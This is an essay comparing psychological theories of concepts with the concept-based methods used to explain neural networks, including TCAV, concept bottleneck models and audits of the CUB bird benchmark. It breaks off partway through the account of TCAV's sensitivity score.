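# Psychological theories of concepts and the concepts used to explain neural networks

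## What psychologists mean by a concept and what explanation methods mean by one

A concept, as most psychologists and many philosophers use the word, is a mental representation that lets a person think about a kind of thing. Someone who has the concept of a bird can recognise a heron, expect it to have feathers and follow a sentence about it. Researchers who explain artificial neural networks also use the word. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights, and a reader can learn almost nothing from the weights alone about why the program gave a particular answer. Concept-based explanation methods describe the network's behaviour in terms people already know, such as "striped" or "has a beak", rather than in terms of single pixels. Each method therefore needs an account of what a concept is. Psychologists have been testing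 such accounts on people since the 1950s, but the two groups may not mean the same thing by the word.

Even psychologists agree on little about what a concept is. In *Concepts and Categories*, Rips, Smith and Medin (2012) report general agreement that a concept is a mental representation, and a common assumption that things belong to a category for some principled reason. They treat the rest as open. Most of the research they review concerns categorisation, which is how a person decides whether something belongs to a category such as birds or chairs. The four main accounts differ over what a person uses to decide.

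### Four accounts from psychology

The oldest account, the classical theory, holds that a concept is a definition. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, use the stock example of the bachelor, a concept that consists of the conditions "not married", "male" and "adult", each necessary and together sufficient. Some everyday concepts do work this way. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, recalls a London judge telling a jury that it could convict for receiving stolen goods only if the accused had the property, someone had previously stolen it, and the accused knew it was stolen. But definitions are often hard to find. In the best-known example, from a 1953 book, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common and found no feature shared by board games, card games and ball games, only overlapping similarities like those among family members.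 Later philosophers have not done much better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Concepts* (2005), there are too few examples of successful definitions and none that is uncontroversial.

Eleanor Rosch tested the idea of family resemblance in experiments. Her work led to prototype theory, which holds that a concept is a summary of the typical properties of a category's members, and that a thing belongs to the category if it has enough of them. People readily rate some members of a category as better examples than others, and Rosch and Carolyn Mervis found in 1975 that items with more of the category's characteristic features are rated higher. A canary, which flies and sings, should therefore be rated a better example of a bird than a penguin, which does neither. People are also quicker to judge that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is. A definition of fruit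 that covers both is compatible with this result but gives no reason to expect it.

According to exemplar theory, a person remembers individual members of a category, rather than a summary of them, and compares each new thing with those members. An unfamiliar heron counts as a bird because it resembles remembered storks and flamingos, whatever the average bird looks like. Exemplar and prototype theories usually predict the same answers, since a thing that resembles many members usually resembles their summary too. In 1978, Medin and Schaffer tested a case where the predictions differ. A prototype model predicts that the number of typical features an item has will influence how people sort it more than its close similarity to particular items from training. Rips and colleagues report that similarity to particular items had the stronger influence.

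Theory-theory, also called the knowledge view, holds that a concept consists partly of causal and explanatory knowledge about its members. It starts from cases where people reject the answer that resemblance gives. When the psychologist Frank Keil told children about a skunk that had come to look like a cat, they said it was still a skunk, even though it looked like a cat whether compared with a summary or with remembered animals. On this view, the children relied on a belief that something other than looks makes an animal the kind of animal it is. *Concepts* describes a problem with the account. If the content of a concept depends on the whole theory around it, two people with different beliefs about animals may not share the concept of a dog.

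None of the four theories has replaced the others. Many researchers now accept that people use summaries, remembered cases and causal knowledge on different occasions. The philosopher Edouard Machery has concluded from the same evidence that psychology should drop the notion of a concept.

### The network side, with stripes as the example

A network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the outputs of earlier layers. A layer of 512 units therefore turns each photograph into 512 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point. Activation space is the space that contains these points, one for each input. A classifier assigns inputs to classes, and the network under study is often a classifier itself, sorting photographs into zebras, horses and so on. A probe is a second, much simpler classifier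 used to predict some property from the activations instead of from the photograph.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual probe as a logistic regression or a similarly simple model. If the probe can predict a property from a network's activations, the activations carry information about that property. A probe alone generally gives no causal evidence about whether the network uses that information for its own task.

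Explanation methods commonly define "striped" for such a network in one of four ways. In an attribute list, "striped" is one of a set of named properties that people choose beforehand, and an annotator marks each photograph 1 if it has the property and 0 if it does not. A direction is a vector in activation space, and a photograph counts as more striped the further its activations lie along it. An example set is a collection of photographs that show stripes, usually with a second collection that do not. A region is a part of activation space, possibly in several pieces, where most of the activations come from striped photographs.

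The direction is the least familiar of these. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) write it as a score, s(z) = w·z + β, where z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that gives the direction, and β shifts the threshold. An input counts as striped if its score is above zero. In an invented example with a two-unit layer, w = (2, −1) and β = −3. A zebra with activations (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 3 = 2 and counts as striped, while a plain horse with activations (1, 2) scores 2 − 2 − 3 = −3 and does not.

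### What the surveys say a concept is

Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed papers from 2017 to July 2023 and found that they define "concept" in "very different ways". They quote one source that defines it as "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object, or even an idea". Instead of choosing one definition, they sort concepts into four types, which they illustrate with bird identification. Symbolic concepts are attributes that people have defined, such as a beak. Unsupervised concept bases are clusters of similar samples that the network has learned, such as a cluster of green birds. Prototypes are training samples or parts of them, such as the pattern of a hooked beak. Textual concepts are pieces of a written description of a class, such as "a bird with bright feathers". The label "prototype" is unfortunate,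 because a psychologist's prototype is a summary that need not match any real member of the category. A whole training sample that a system keeps for later comparison is much nearer to what psychologists call an exemplar.

Other surveys give a single definition. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) defines concepts as abstract entities that humans can understand, that many data samples share, and that bear directly on the prediction. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept by default as any notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". *Interpreto* (2025), a paper on a software library, instead places concepts inside the network, as "interpretable computational features used by the model". Kůr and colleagues define a concept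 much more abstractly, as any function that gives each possible input a number between 0 and 1.

These four definitions differ in what they count as a concept. Suppose a network tells cars from aeroplanes, and a probe can detect from its activations whether a picture contains stripes. Lee and colleagues would count "striped" as a concept because English has a word for it, but Sinha and Zhang would not, because stripes are irrelevant to the task. "Striped" also fails the condition in *Interpreto* that the model must use the feature. Even the position of Poeta and colleagues is inconsistent. Lee and colleagues quote them as requiring that concepts be important for the model's decisions, yet the four types in the 2025 survey do not include that condition.

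Suppose a network responds reliably to a texture that nobody has a word for. The default of Lee and colleagues seems to rule it out as a concept, unless a long enough description will do. It does count if a concept can be a cluster in the sense of Poeta and colleagues. The instructions for a user study in *FaCT* (2025), in which people judged 46 collections of images, said that a concept may be visually clear but hard to find a word for. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, goes further and allows that networks may learn non-human concepts, though he holds that the evidence is against their keeping concepts in individual units. Nearly everything counts as a concept under the function of Kůr and colleagues, including a rule that gives 1 to every photograph with an odd number of green pixels. That breadth helps them prove theorems that cover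 many methods at once, but a psychological theory has to separate concepts from arbitrary sortings, which their function does not do.

Some researchers have declined to define "concept". *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) says that a precise definition "is not easy" and lists three requirements for an explanation instead. First, examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own and mean much the same to different people. Second, they should look similar to each other and different from examples of other concepts. Third, the concept's presence should be necessary for the network to predict the class correctly. The similarity requirement is close to what Rosch's followers say about categories. Prototype theory has no counterpart to the necessity requirement, since it does not require any single feature to be present.

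### Three places where a theory of concepts can apply

Part of this disagreement goes away once we ask which part of a method each definition describes. Lee and colleagues point out that a concept representation has one part that people can interpret, usually a set of examples or a text, and another in the network, usually the parameters of a function that links the concept to activations. The display shown to the reader is a third part of the method, and it need not match either of these. A definition can therefore describe how the analyst specifies the concept, how the network is said to encode it, or how the explanation presents it.

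TCAV, a widely used method that Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, differs in how it specifies, encodes and presents a concept. To test whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier, an analyst specifies the concept by collecting photographs that show stripes and others that do not. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates them. The weights of that classifier give a direction, called the concept activation vector, which encodes the concept. The method then measures how sensitive the network's "zebra" score is to movement along that direction, and the analyst presents the result as a number labelled "striped".

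Other methods differ in how a concept is specified, how the network represents it, and how it is presented to the user. A concept bottleneck model is a network that must predict named attributes before it predicts a label. Each concept is specified by a word with annotations, represented by one unit of a layer, and presented as the same word. Methods that discover concepts by themselves leave the naming until the end. In ICE, the example that Kůr and colleagues work through, the user supplies photographs of one class and says how many concepts to look for. The method finds that number of directions and displays typical images for each. A person then names the concepts, if a name comes to mind.

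Naming concepts only after finding them in the network is a substantial step. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (2023) treats it as explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a rough notion with a more exact one. In its hypothetical example, an expert looks at what a network has learned about zebras and names the concepts "scar", "blurred stripes" and "mare". A different expert might well have chosen other words for the same activations.

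A claim such as "this method assumes the exemplar theory" is incomplete until it specifies which part of the method it describes. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) shows how easily these parts are confused. The review introduces concepts as groupings of similar examples, which it links to the way people reason, and then turns to methods that characterise a concept by a vector. A grouping of examples may fairly describe the photographs an analyst collects, but whether it also describes the vector depends on how the method applies the vector to a new photograph.

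### Three questions to put to each method

The psychological accounts can be compared because each explains what a person stores, how the person compares a new case with it, and what decides whether the case belongs to the concept.

| Account | What the person stores | How a new case meets it | What decides membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical theory | A list of conditions | Check of each condition in turn | Every condition holds |
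| Prototype theory | A summary of typical properties | Similarity to the summary | Enough similarity, or more than to rival summaries |
| Exemplar theory | Remembered individual members | Similarity to the members in memory | Which category has the most similar members |
| Theory-theory | Causal and explanatory beliefs | Reasoning about what would explain the case | The hidden nature or origin that the beliefs treat as essential |

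These questions also apply to methods for explaining networks, though the answers are usually in the formulas rather than the prose. In the two-unit example, the direction is stored as two weights and a threshold. An input is compared with it by multiplication and addition, and counts as an instance of the concept if the score is above zero. Once the direction has been fitted, an analyst could delete all the striped photographs without changing any later result. This makes it hard to call the encoding a set of exemplars just because the specification was one.

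### The concept and the information attached to it

All three questions are about the information that someone uses to sort things. Psychologists often call that information the concept, but "concept" can also mean the representation itself, such as the item in thought that refers to snakes, whatever its owner believes about them. The difference matters when the beliefs are wrong, as in Hampton's example of a person who thinks that snakes are slimy. This person has the wrong concept of a snake in the first sense, but in the second sense has the right concept, since it picks out the right animals, and a false belief about them. Laurence and Margolis warn of the same ambiguity in the word "application", which can mean that a thing really falls under a concept or that somebody judges that it does.

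According to conceptual atomism, as *Concepts* describes it, a concept is a representation that has no internal structure and gets its meaning from its relation to the world. Laurence and Margolis combine such an atomic core with a prototype, a small theory and whatever else a person has linked to it. On their view, the four accounts need not compete, because they describe different things attached to one representation.

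The distinction applies fairly well to networks. In the notation of Kůr and colleagues, c(x) is the concept as a function of the input, here whether photograph x shows stripes, and e(h(x)) is a probe's output given the activations h(x). The analyst tries to bring e(h(x)) close to c(x). Where they differ, the probe has misclassified the photograph, much as a person may mistake a stick for a snake. But the analyst's labels fix c. If every striped photograph in the analyst's collection happens to show an animal on the savannah, nothing in the weights w makes them stand for stripes rather than for dry grass. A person's concept of stripes presumably gets its reference in some way other than from someone else's labelled photographs, though philosophers disagree about how. Comparisons between psychological theories and explanation methods are therefore better justified for the information used in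 sorting than for reference.

### Otsuka's fourfold classification

*What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) tries to map theories of concepts onto machine learning. It divides accounts from philosophy, psychology and computer science into four approaches and gives each its own mathematics.

The classical theory of concepts belongs to abstractionism. In this view, we form the concept of a mammal by leaving out the differences between humans, tigers and dogs, and we repeat the step to form the concept of an animal. Each concept has an intent, the properties that define it, and an extent, the things that have those properties. As a concept becomes more abstract, its intent shrinks and its extent grows. The concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a nearest common generalisation and a nearest common specialisation.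 Otsuka finds this structure in the expert systems of early artificial intelligence, which stored medical knowledge as hierarchies of terms.

The similarity approach represents things as points in a space with a distance. If xᵢ(a) is the value of thing a on property i, and wᵢ is the weight of that property, one simple distance between a and b is the sum of wᵢ|xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(b)| over all the properties. A concept is a cluster in this space that need not have a sharp boundary. This approach includes prototype theory, exemplar theory, and the vectors that language models use to represent words.

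The functional approach answers the objection that both of these allow pointless concepts. Leaving out the differences between cherries and raw meat can give a concept of red juicy food, and joining clusters can give equally pointless regions, so something must restrict which combinations count. Otsuka takes the restriction from the nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze's idea that a concept is a law about how features depend on one another. For example, an animal's way of breathing has to suit its way of moving. For "healthy food", nutritional knowledge supplies a function from foods to their calories, fibre and protein, and the concept covers the foods whose values fall in the right range. Otsuka links this approach to theory-theory, and in machine learning to models that represent, for example, all human faces as a smooth curved surface inside a larger space.

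On the invariance approach, having a concept means knowing which changes leave a thing the same. If g is a change to an input x, such as turning a photograph, and φ is the representation, then φ is invariant when φ(g(x)) = φ(x). It is equivariant when φ(g(x)) = ψ(g)(φ(x)), where ψ(g) is the matching change inside the representation. If a picture of a striped shirt is tilted, a good representation of "striped" should stay the same, while a good representation of the stripes' angle should turn with the shirt. Otsuka does not tie this approach to any of the four psychological accounts, though the approach draws on work by the psychologists James Gibson and Lawrence Barsalou on how people anticipate changes in what they see.

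Otsuka also distinguishes feature-first work, which builds concepts out of properties that people can name, from representation-first work, which tries to break down what a network has learned into such properties. The attribute list is feature-first, and the directions that ICE finds are representation-first.

The classification is too coarse for explanation methods because it puts prototypes and exemplars in the same class, so it can't be used to distinguish a region of activation space that works like a summary from one that works like a stock of remembered cases. Otsuka even describes exemplar theory as comparison with a representative instance, an actual robin or sparrow, whereas in the account that Rips and colleagues give, a person compares the new bird with the many birds in memory. A single representative robin would work much more like a prototype. The link between theory-theory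 and functions is also looser than the others, and Otsuka offers it as one of several possible readings. Otsuka compares the mathematical form of the models without claiming that people or brains work in any of these ways, and leaves it to experiments to find out which of the models, if any, describes human thinking.

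## Concept bottleneck models and the classical theory of definitions

Of the methods introduced so far, the concept bottleneck model looks most like the classical theory. People name a set of attributes, and the model checks a photograph for each one, then picks a label using only those results. On the standard benchmark, the training labels describe each bird species as if it had a definition. But the model's arithmetic for getting from attributes to a species is closer to prototype theory.

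### From photograph to species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on knee x-rays and on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The model combines two functions, ŷ = f(g(x)). For the birds, a large image network g computes 112 scores, ĉ = g(x), from the photograph x, one for each attribute, such as "black wings" or "curved beak". A single further layer f, the label layer, computes the species ŷ from these scores alone.

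A user can read the scores and overwrite them. If the model has missed the black wings, the user can set that score high and rerun the label layer, which may then give a different species. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the true attribute values. They replaced related attributes together, because someone looking at a wing can report its colour without answering yes or no for every colour on the list.

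The meaning of a score depends partly on how the model is trained. In independent training, g learns to predict the attribute labels, and f learns to predict the species from the true attribute labels. In sequential training, f learns from the scores that g produces. In joint training, both learn together to reduce the species error plus λ times the attribute error, so g's scores can match the attribute labels less closely if that helps to identify the species. On CUB, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of the test photographs, the independent model 24.0%, and an ordinary network without attribute labels 17.5%. In a joint model for knee x-rays with a very small λ, replacing the predicted attributes with the true ones slightly increased the error, so f was evidently not using a score such as "bone spur" as a radiologist would.

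### A weighted sum beside a definition

For each species y, the label layer of the bird model computes a total:

s_y = b_y + w_y1 ĉ₁ + w_y2 ĉ₂ + … + w_yk ĉ_k

Here ĉ₁ to ĉ_k are the attribute scores, each w is the weight of one attribute for species y, and b_y is a constant. The model predicts the species with the highest total.

A classical definition can be written as a product of features. Smith and Medin (1981) illustrate the classical view with the square, which has four defining features: it is a closed figure, it has four sides, its sides are equal and its angles are equal. If cᵢ is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent, a thing is a square exactly when c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × c₄ = 1. One missing feature makes the product zero, whereas in a sum the other features can make up for it.

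Suppose a label layer identifies a species by giving weight 2 to a curved beak, 2 to a striped chest and 1 to a white throat, and requires a total above 2.5. A bird with the beak and the throat but no stripes scores 3 and counts as a member, though a definition that listed all three features would exclude it. If the cut-off is 4.5, only a bird with all three counts, as the definition requires. With a cut-off of 0.5, any one feature is enough. Hampton's *Concepts as Prototypes* makes the general point that a rule of similarity to a prototype can sometimes coincide with a conjunction or a disjunction. A linear label layer can therefore express a definition, but only if training happens to produce suitable weights.

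Graded scores make this less likely. In the sequential and joint bird models, the label layer receives raw scores, which have no upper limit and are negative when the model predicts that an attribute is more likely absent than present. In the invented case, raw scores of 4, −1 and −1 give 8 − 2 − 1 = 5, which exceeds even the strict cut-off of 4.5, although the model detected neither the stripes nor the white throat.

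All this is close to the version of prototype theory that treats a prototype as a list of weighted features. Hampton describes things whose match to the prototype is near the criterion for membership as borderline cases, and things far above it as typical members. His examples include the 1994 edition of the American psychiatric manual, under which a patient can qualify for a diagnosis by having N of M listed symptoms. That rule is a weighted sum with equal weights. When something could belong to several categories, it is assigned to the one with the most similar prototype, much as the model picks the species with the highest total. Sums of this kind can only separate categories that a flat boundary divides, and psychologists have tested whether the same restriction applies to people.

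One difference is that people usually cannot state the rule they use to sort things, whereas anyone can inspect the weights of a label layer. Hampton counts this inability among the main signs that a concept has a prototype. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) describe the usual explanation of a prediction as a list of these weights, which show how much each attribute contributes to it. Many designs push most of the weights to zero to keep the list short.

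### How the bird benchmark builds definitions into its labels

The case for a classical reading rests on the labels. In the original CUB data, crowdworkers who were not bird experts marked 312 attributes, with one worker per photograph. The marks are noisy, since one worker might call a species' belly red and another might call it rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore settled each attribute by majority vote within the species. If more than half of the crow photographs are marked as showing black wings, every crow photograph gets that label. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had, which left 112. As a result, every photograph of a species has the same list of ones and zeros.

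These lists meet both classical conditions. Within the labelled data, each attribute on the crow's list is necessary for being a crow, because the vote assigned it to every crow. The whole list is sufficient, because *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes each species' list as unique. Few natural categories fit the classical theory so neatly, and these do so only because of how the researchers processed the data.

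The vote can mislabel birds in species whose sexes differ in plumage. Male northern cardinals are red and females are mostly brown. If most of the photographs show males, the vote labels every female's body as red and not brown. If no colour appears in at least half the photographs, the vote assigns the species no colour. Koh and colleagues acknowledge exceptions for sex, age and hidden body parts, and say that the approximation is mostly true for this dataset.

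The vote also discards how often each attribute appears within a species, which is the information a prototype theorist would most want to keep. An attribute becomes 1 whether it appears in 51% or 99% of a species' photographs. In independent training, the label layer learns from at most 200 different attribute lists, and these lists don't distinguish attributes that are typical of a species from those that are merely common.

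A definition lets us infer a species from its attributes, but here the inference also works in reverse. A model can recognise the bird by any means, look up its species in a table of 200 attribute lists, and output the matching list. Saralajew and colleagues point out that such a model would reach 100% attribute accuracy without examining the evidence for any attribute.

### Label layers that state rules

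Replacing the weighted sum can put definitions in the model as well as in the labels. A layer of logical rules can define a species in the classical sense, with a condition such as "curved beak and striped chest and not white throat". A decision tree tests one attribute at a time, and each path from the first test to an answer is a conjunction. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) cites several interpretable nonlinear label layers, including one that David Debot and colleagues published in 2024.

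Decision trees could also handle the cardinals if each photograph had its own labels. One route would lead to "cardinal" through the red body and another through the brown one. But then neither colour would be necessary for being a cardinal, and the definition would be a list of alternatives. In *Representation of Concepts*, Hampton presents the classical view as typically requiring a single conjunction of necessary features. Rules also need yes-or-no inputs, so the designer has to choose a cut-off for each attribute score. The rule then specifies exactly how the species depends on the attributes, but not what makes a beak curved.

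### Attributes that nobody has defined

This is an old problem for definitions. Even with "bachelor", one can ask what makes someone an adult, and then what the terms in that answer mean. The definitions have to stop at something that is not defined.

In a bottleneck model, the definitions stop after one step. Nobody specifies how far a beak must bend to count as curved, so the network learns this from photographs that crowdworkers have labeled. It usually computes the score for "curved beak" as a weighted sum of image features, which makes the attribute a direction in activation space, like "striped" in the zebra classifier. Even with a perfect rule layer, a bottleneck model defines species by attributes it has learned from examples.

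The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar argument against prototype theory. According to Hampton's *Similarity and Categorization*, Fodor objected that two things can be similar overall only if some of their smaller features are identical. A prototype would then be a complicated definition, with many alternatives, that people use without being aware of it. Hampton's first reply is that the smaller features need not be all-or-nothing either. The bottleneck model uses such graded features. For example, it can give a beak a score of 0.6 for "curved" and use that score to calculate the total for the species.

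Definitions can still be useful despite the regress. A judge can apply the definition of receiving stolen goods without defining "knew" if people can tell well enough whether someone knew. By the same standard, "curved beak" can be part of a definition if the model's score for it responds to the beak.

### What the attribute scores respond to

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues examined this by first comparing the species-level lists with the workers' original marks on single photographs. The two agree on about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs, or about 84% counting only the marks of which workers were most certain. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker marked an attribute as present that is absent from the species list. A model that reproduced the workers' marks perfectly would therefore score about 82% on the benchmark, whereas the bird models of Koh and colleagues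 score about 97%. Those models can only do so by predicting what is usual for the species, whether or not it is visible. Some of the gap comes from errors by workers, a few of whom marked tails and bodies in photographs that show only a head.

The next test measured how much the attributes reveal about the species. Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the true attribute marks for each photograph, without the photograph. The best classifier, a small neural network, named the right species 37.5% of the time. Boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, did no better. Widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as a reference point, not a ceiling, because the marks are noisy and a network may detect differences of degree that a yes-or-no mark leaves out. Still, the gap is too large to assume, without further evidence, that the attributes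 explain the bottleneck models' higher accuracy.

To find the source of the extra accuracy, they varied how much of the photograph each attribute score could depend on. They trained each network only on the species-level attribute lists, froze its scores, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from the scores.

| Image area behind each feature | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
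|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Moving to 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points but attribute accuracy by only about 5. Much of the information about species in the scores therefore came from outside any small patch, and attribute accuracy barely reflected its loss. The comparison is limited because changing the network may alter more than the patch size, as Saralajew and colleagues say, and because very small patches cut off shapes and patterns that a person would also need to see. The 43% is also not strictly comparable with the 37.5%, because the local network learned from species-level lists. When it learned from the marks on single photographs, the figure was 25%.

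Even with small patches, the network often scored an attribute from the wrong part of the bird. With 33-pixel patches, one can trace each score to the patch that produced it and measure the distance to the named part. After training on species-level lists, the patch was close to the right place for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes and 1% of tail attributes. The head is the best clue to the species, so when every photograph of a species has the same list, the head is also a good clue to every attribute on it. Training on attributes marked separately for each photograph changed the figures to 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes.

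Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the body part that an attribute describes, to see whether the attribute's score would drop. In the local network the score dropped by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, far more than when they blurred a random area. Most of this drop came from the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head attributes by 0.755, while blurring another part lowered that part's scores by only 0.135. They ran the same test on a concept embedding model, a variant that passes the label layer a short vector for each attribute rather than just a score. Its scores dropped by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so someone reading the scores would have found almost no sign of what had changed the prediction.

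For the classical theory, what the attribute scores depend on matters more than the shape of the label layer. If the score for a striped chest depends on the bird's head, the model has not checked whether the chest is striped. It has inferred the chest pattern from the kind of bird, whereas a definition requires the kind to be inferred from the attributes.

Attribute training does have some effect on what a model relies on. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test photographs and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so it appears against many backgrounds in training and the background is less useful for predicting it. The two experiments are consistent if attribute labels make a network rely more on the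 bird without making it rely on the right part of the bird.

### Leakage and incomplete attribute lists

Leakage occurs when an attribute score carries information about the label that the attribute itself does not. In an illustration from Debole and colleagues, a model that sorts photographs of celebrities by sex encodes the name of a basketball team in its "young" score, because the name helps it to identify men. In symbols, leakage is I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where C is the true attribute, Ĉ is the model's score for it, Y is the label, and I is the amount of information one variable carries about another.

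Most researchers regard leakage as a fault, but Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary whenever the attribute list is incomplete. A list is complete if the photograph adds nothing about the label once the attributes are known. Real lists seldom are, because someone has to think of the attributes and pay for the photographs to be annotated with them. A model cannot recognise reptiles reliably from a list that omits scales, for example, unless information about scales reaches the label layer another way.

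Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the extra information covers what the attributes miss and the information about each attribute stays in its own part of the representation, so that a user can correct one attribute without disturbing the rest. To encourage both, he adds a training penalty for species errors that remain after the true attribute values replace the predicted ones.

He tested this on a version of CUB with only 22 attributes. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3% species accuracy, against 47.6% for a model without leakage, and predicted the attributes almost equally well. On average, the two models had 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species in common, about as many as two separately trained models without leakage. Without the penalty, the number fell to 2.0. With the penalty, the unnamed units therefore seem to have supplemented the attributes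 rather than replaced them.

This is a good reason to build models with such units, but it counts against treating the attributes as definitions of the species. If the 22 attributes defined the species, 500 unnamed units could not add 26 percentage points of accuracy. His measures also do not track where in the photograph the evidence for a score lies, so they would not detect a model that scores a wing attribute using evidence from the head. Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be benign and ask only that researchers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before they credit it to the attributes.

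*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes that an incomplete attribute list and a label layer of the wrong form both lower accuracy and raise leakage scores. The two problems can therefore be hard to tell apart. For example, if identifying a species requires a rule that no weighted sum of attributes can express, leakage may rise even though the attribute list is complete.

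### Attributes as an aid to human decisions

An attribute list could be useful to people without being a definition. Bogani and colleagues tested this with 705 people in two studies. Participants sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate ones in the first study, and photographs of sparrows into two species, Le Conte's and Savannah, in the other. Each model used six attributes, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds, and a linear label layer. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's label, some saw the label and the attributes, and some could also change the attributes and watch the label update. Everyone judged ten items, and the model was wrong on two.

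| Help from the model | Emails, correct answers | Sparrows, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and attributes | 83% | 82% |
| Label and attributes that users can change | 83% | 83% |

For the emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, and no kind was reliably better than another. For the sparrows, only the two kinds that included attributes were reliably better than no help, though neither was reliably better than the label alone. But when the model was wrong about an email, people who saw the attributes but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

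About a third of the people who could change attributes never did. Without them, that group's accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86%, just reliably above the 79% for the label alone. The remaining participants may have been more motivated, although the same exclusion made no difference for the emails. Participants mostly changed attributes that needed correcting. For the sparrows, they changed 33% of the attributes the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right.

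People can evidently use "striped chest" without a definition, as long as they can see the chest. Bogani and colleagues chose sparrow photographs in which all six attributes were visible and checked the labels by hand, because labels taken from the species-level lists can include a striped chest even when the bird is photographed from behind.

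## Concept vectors and the prototype theory

In a bottleneck model, the score for an attribute such as "curved beak" is usually a position along a direction in activation space. Analysts can find similar directions in networks that weren't trained on attributes by comparing photographs that show a concept with photographs that don't. The simplest method subtracts the average activation of one set from that of the other. An average of examples seems much like a prototype, and sorting photographs into two groups along this direction can give exactly the same results as matching each photograph to the nearer of two prototypes. The similarity is much weaker for typicality, which prototype theory was developed to explain.

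### Family resemblance and typicality

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, gave 400 students the names of ordinary things, such as a chair or an orange, and asked them to list the attributes of each in a minute and a half. The things came from six categories, including furniture, vehicles and fruit, with 20 members in each. Four categories had only one attribute that applied to all their members, which for fruit was "you eat it", and the other two had none.

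Each attribute then received a weight equal to the number of members that had it. A member's family resemblance is the sum of its attributes' weights. In a later experiment in the same paper, one category consisted of the letter strings JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. J occurs in one string, X in two, P in three, H in four and M in five, so JXPHM scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. PHMQB, from the middle of the series, scores 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 21. Students made fewer errors in learning the high-scoring strings and later rated them as more typical.

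For the everyday categories, correlations between family resemblance and people's typicality ratings ranged from 0.84 to 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. Other participants judged how similar the members of a category were to each other. On a map made from these judgments, the members with high family resemblance lay near the centre.

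Typical members also have little in common with rival categories. The more typical a picture of a car was, the fewer attributes it shared with trucks, buses and motorcycles (a correlation of −0.86). Rosch and Mervis used letter strings to vary this overlap on its own. Students made 7.1 errors on strings that shared few letters with the rival category and 12.6 on strings that shared many.

Rosch and Mervis offered this as a description of how categories are structured, not of what happens in people's minds. Prototype theory adds that people store a summary of each category, an idea Hampton traces to a 1968 experiment by Michael Posner and Steven Keele, who made categories by distorting patterns of nine dots. People who had seen only distorted versions could easily classify the original pattern. According to the theory, people waver over items whose similarity to the summary is close to the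 threshold for membership. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, had 30 students judge 540 item-category pairs twice. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about items like bookends and often changed their answers.

### From example photographs to a sensitivity score

To find the concept activation vector (CAV) for stripes, TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate striped photographs from others by their activations. The CAV, v, has length 1, is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points to the striped side. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) ran some of their tests of the method with only 30 photographs of a concept, and used random photographs as the other set.

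Now take one photograph of a zebra. Let h be its activations at that layer, and let g(h) be the "zebra" score that the rest of the network computes from them. The sensitivity of that score to stripes is the rate at which it changes as the activations move along v:

S = lim (ε → 0) [g(h + εv) − g(h)] / ε = ∇g(h) · v

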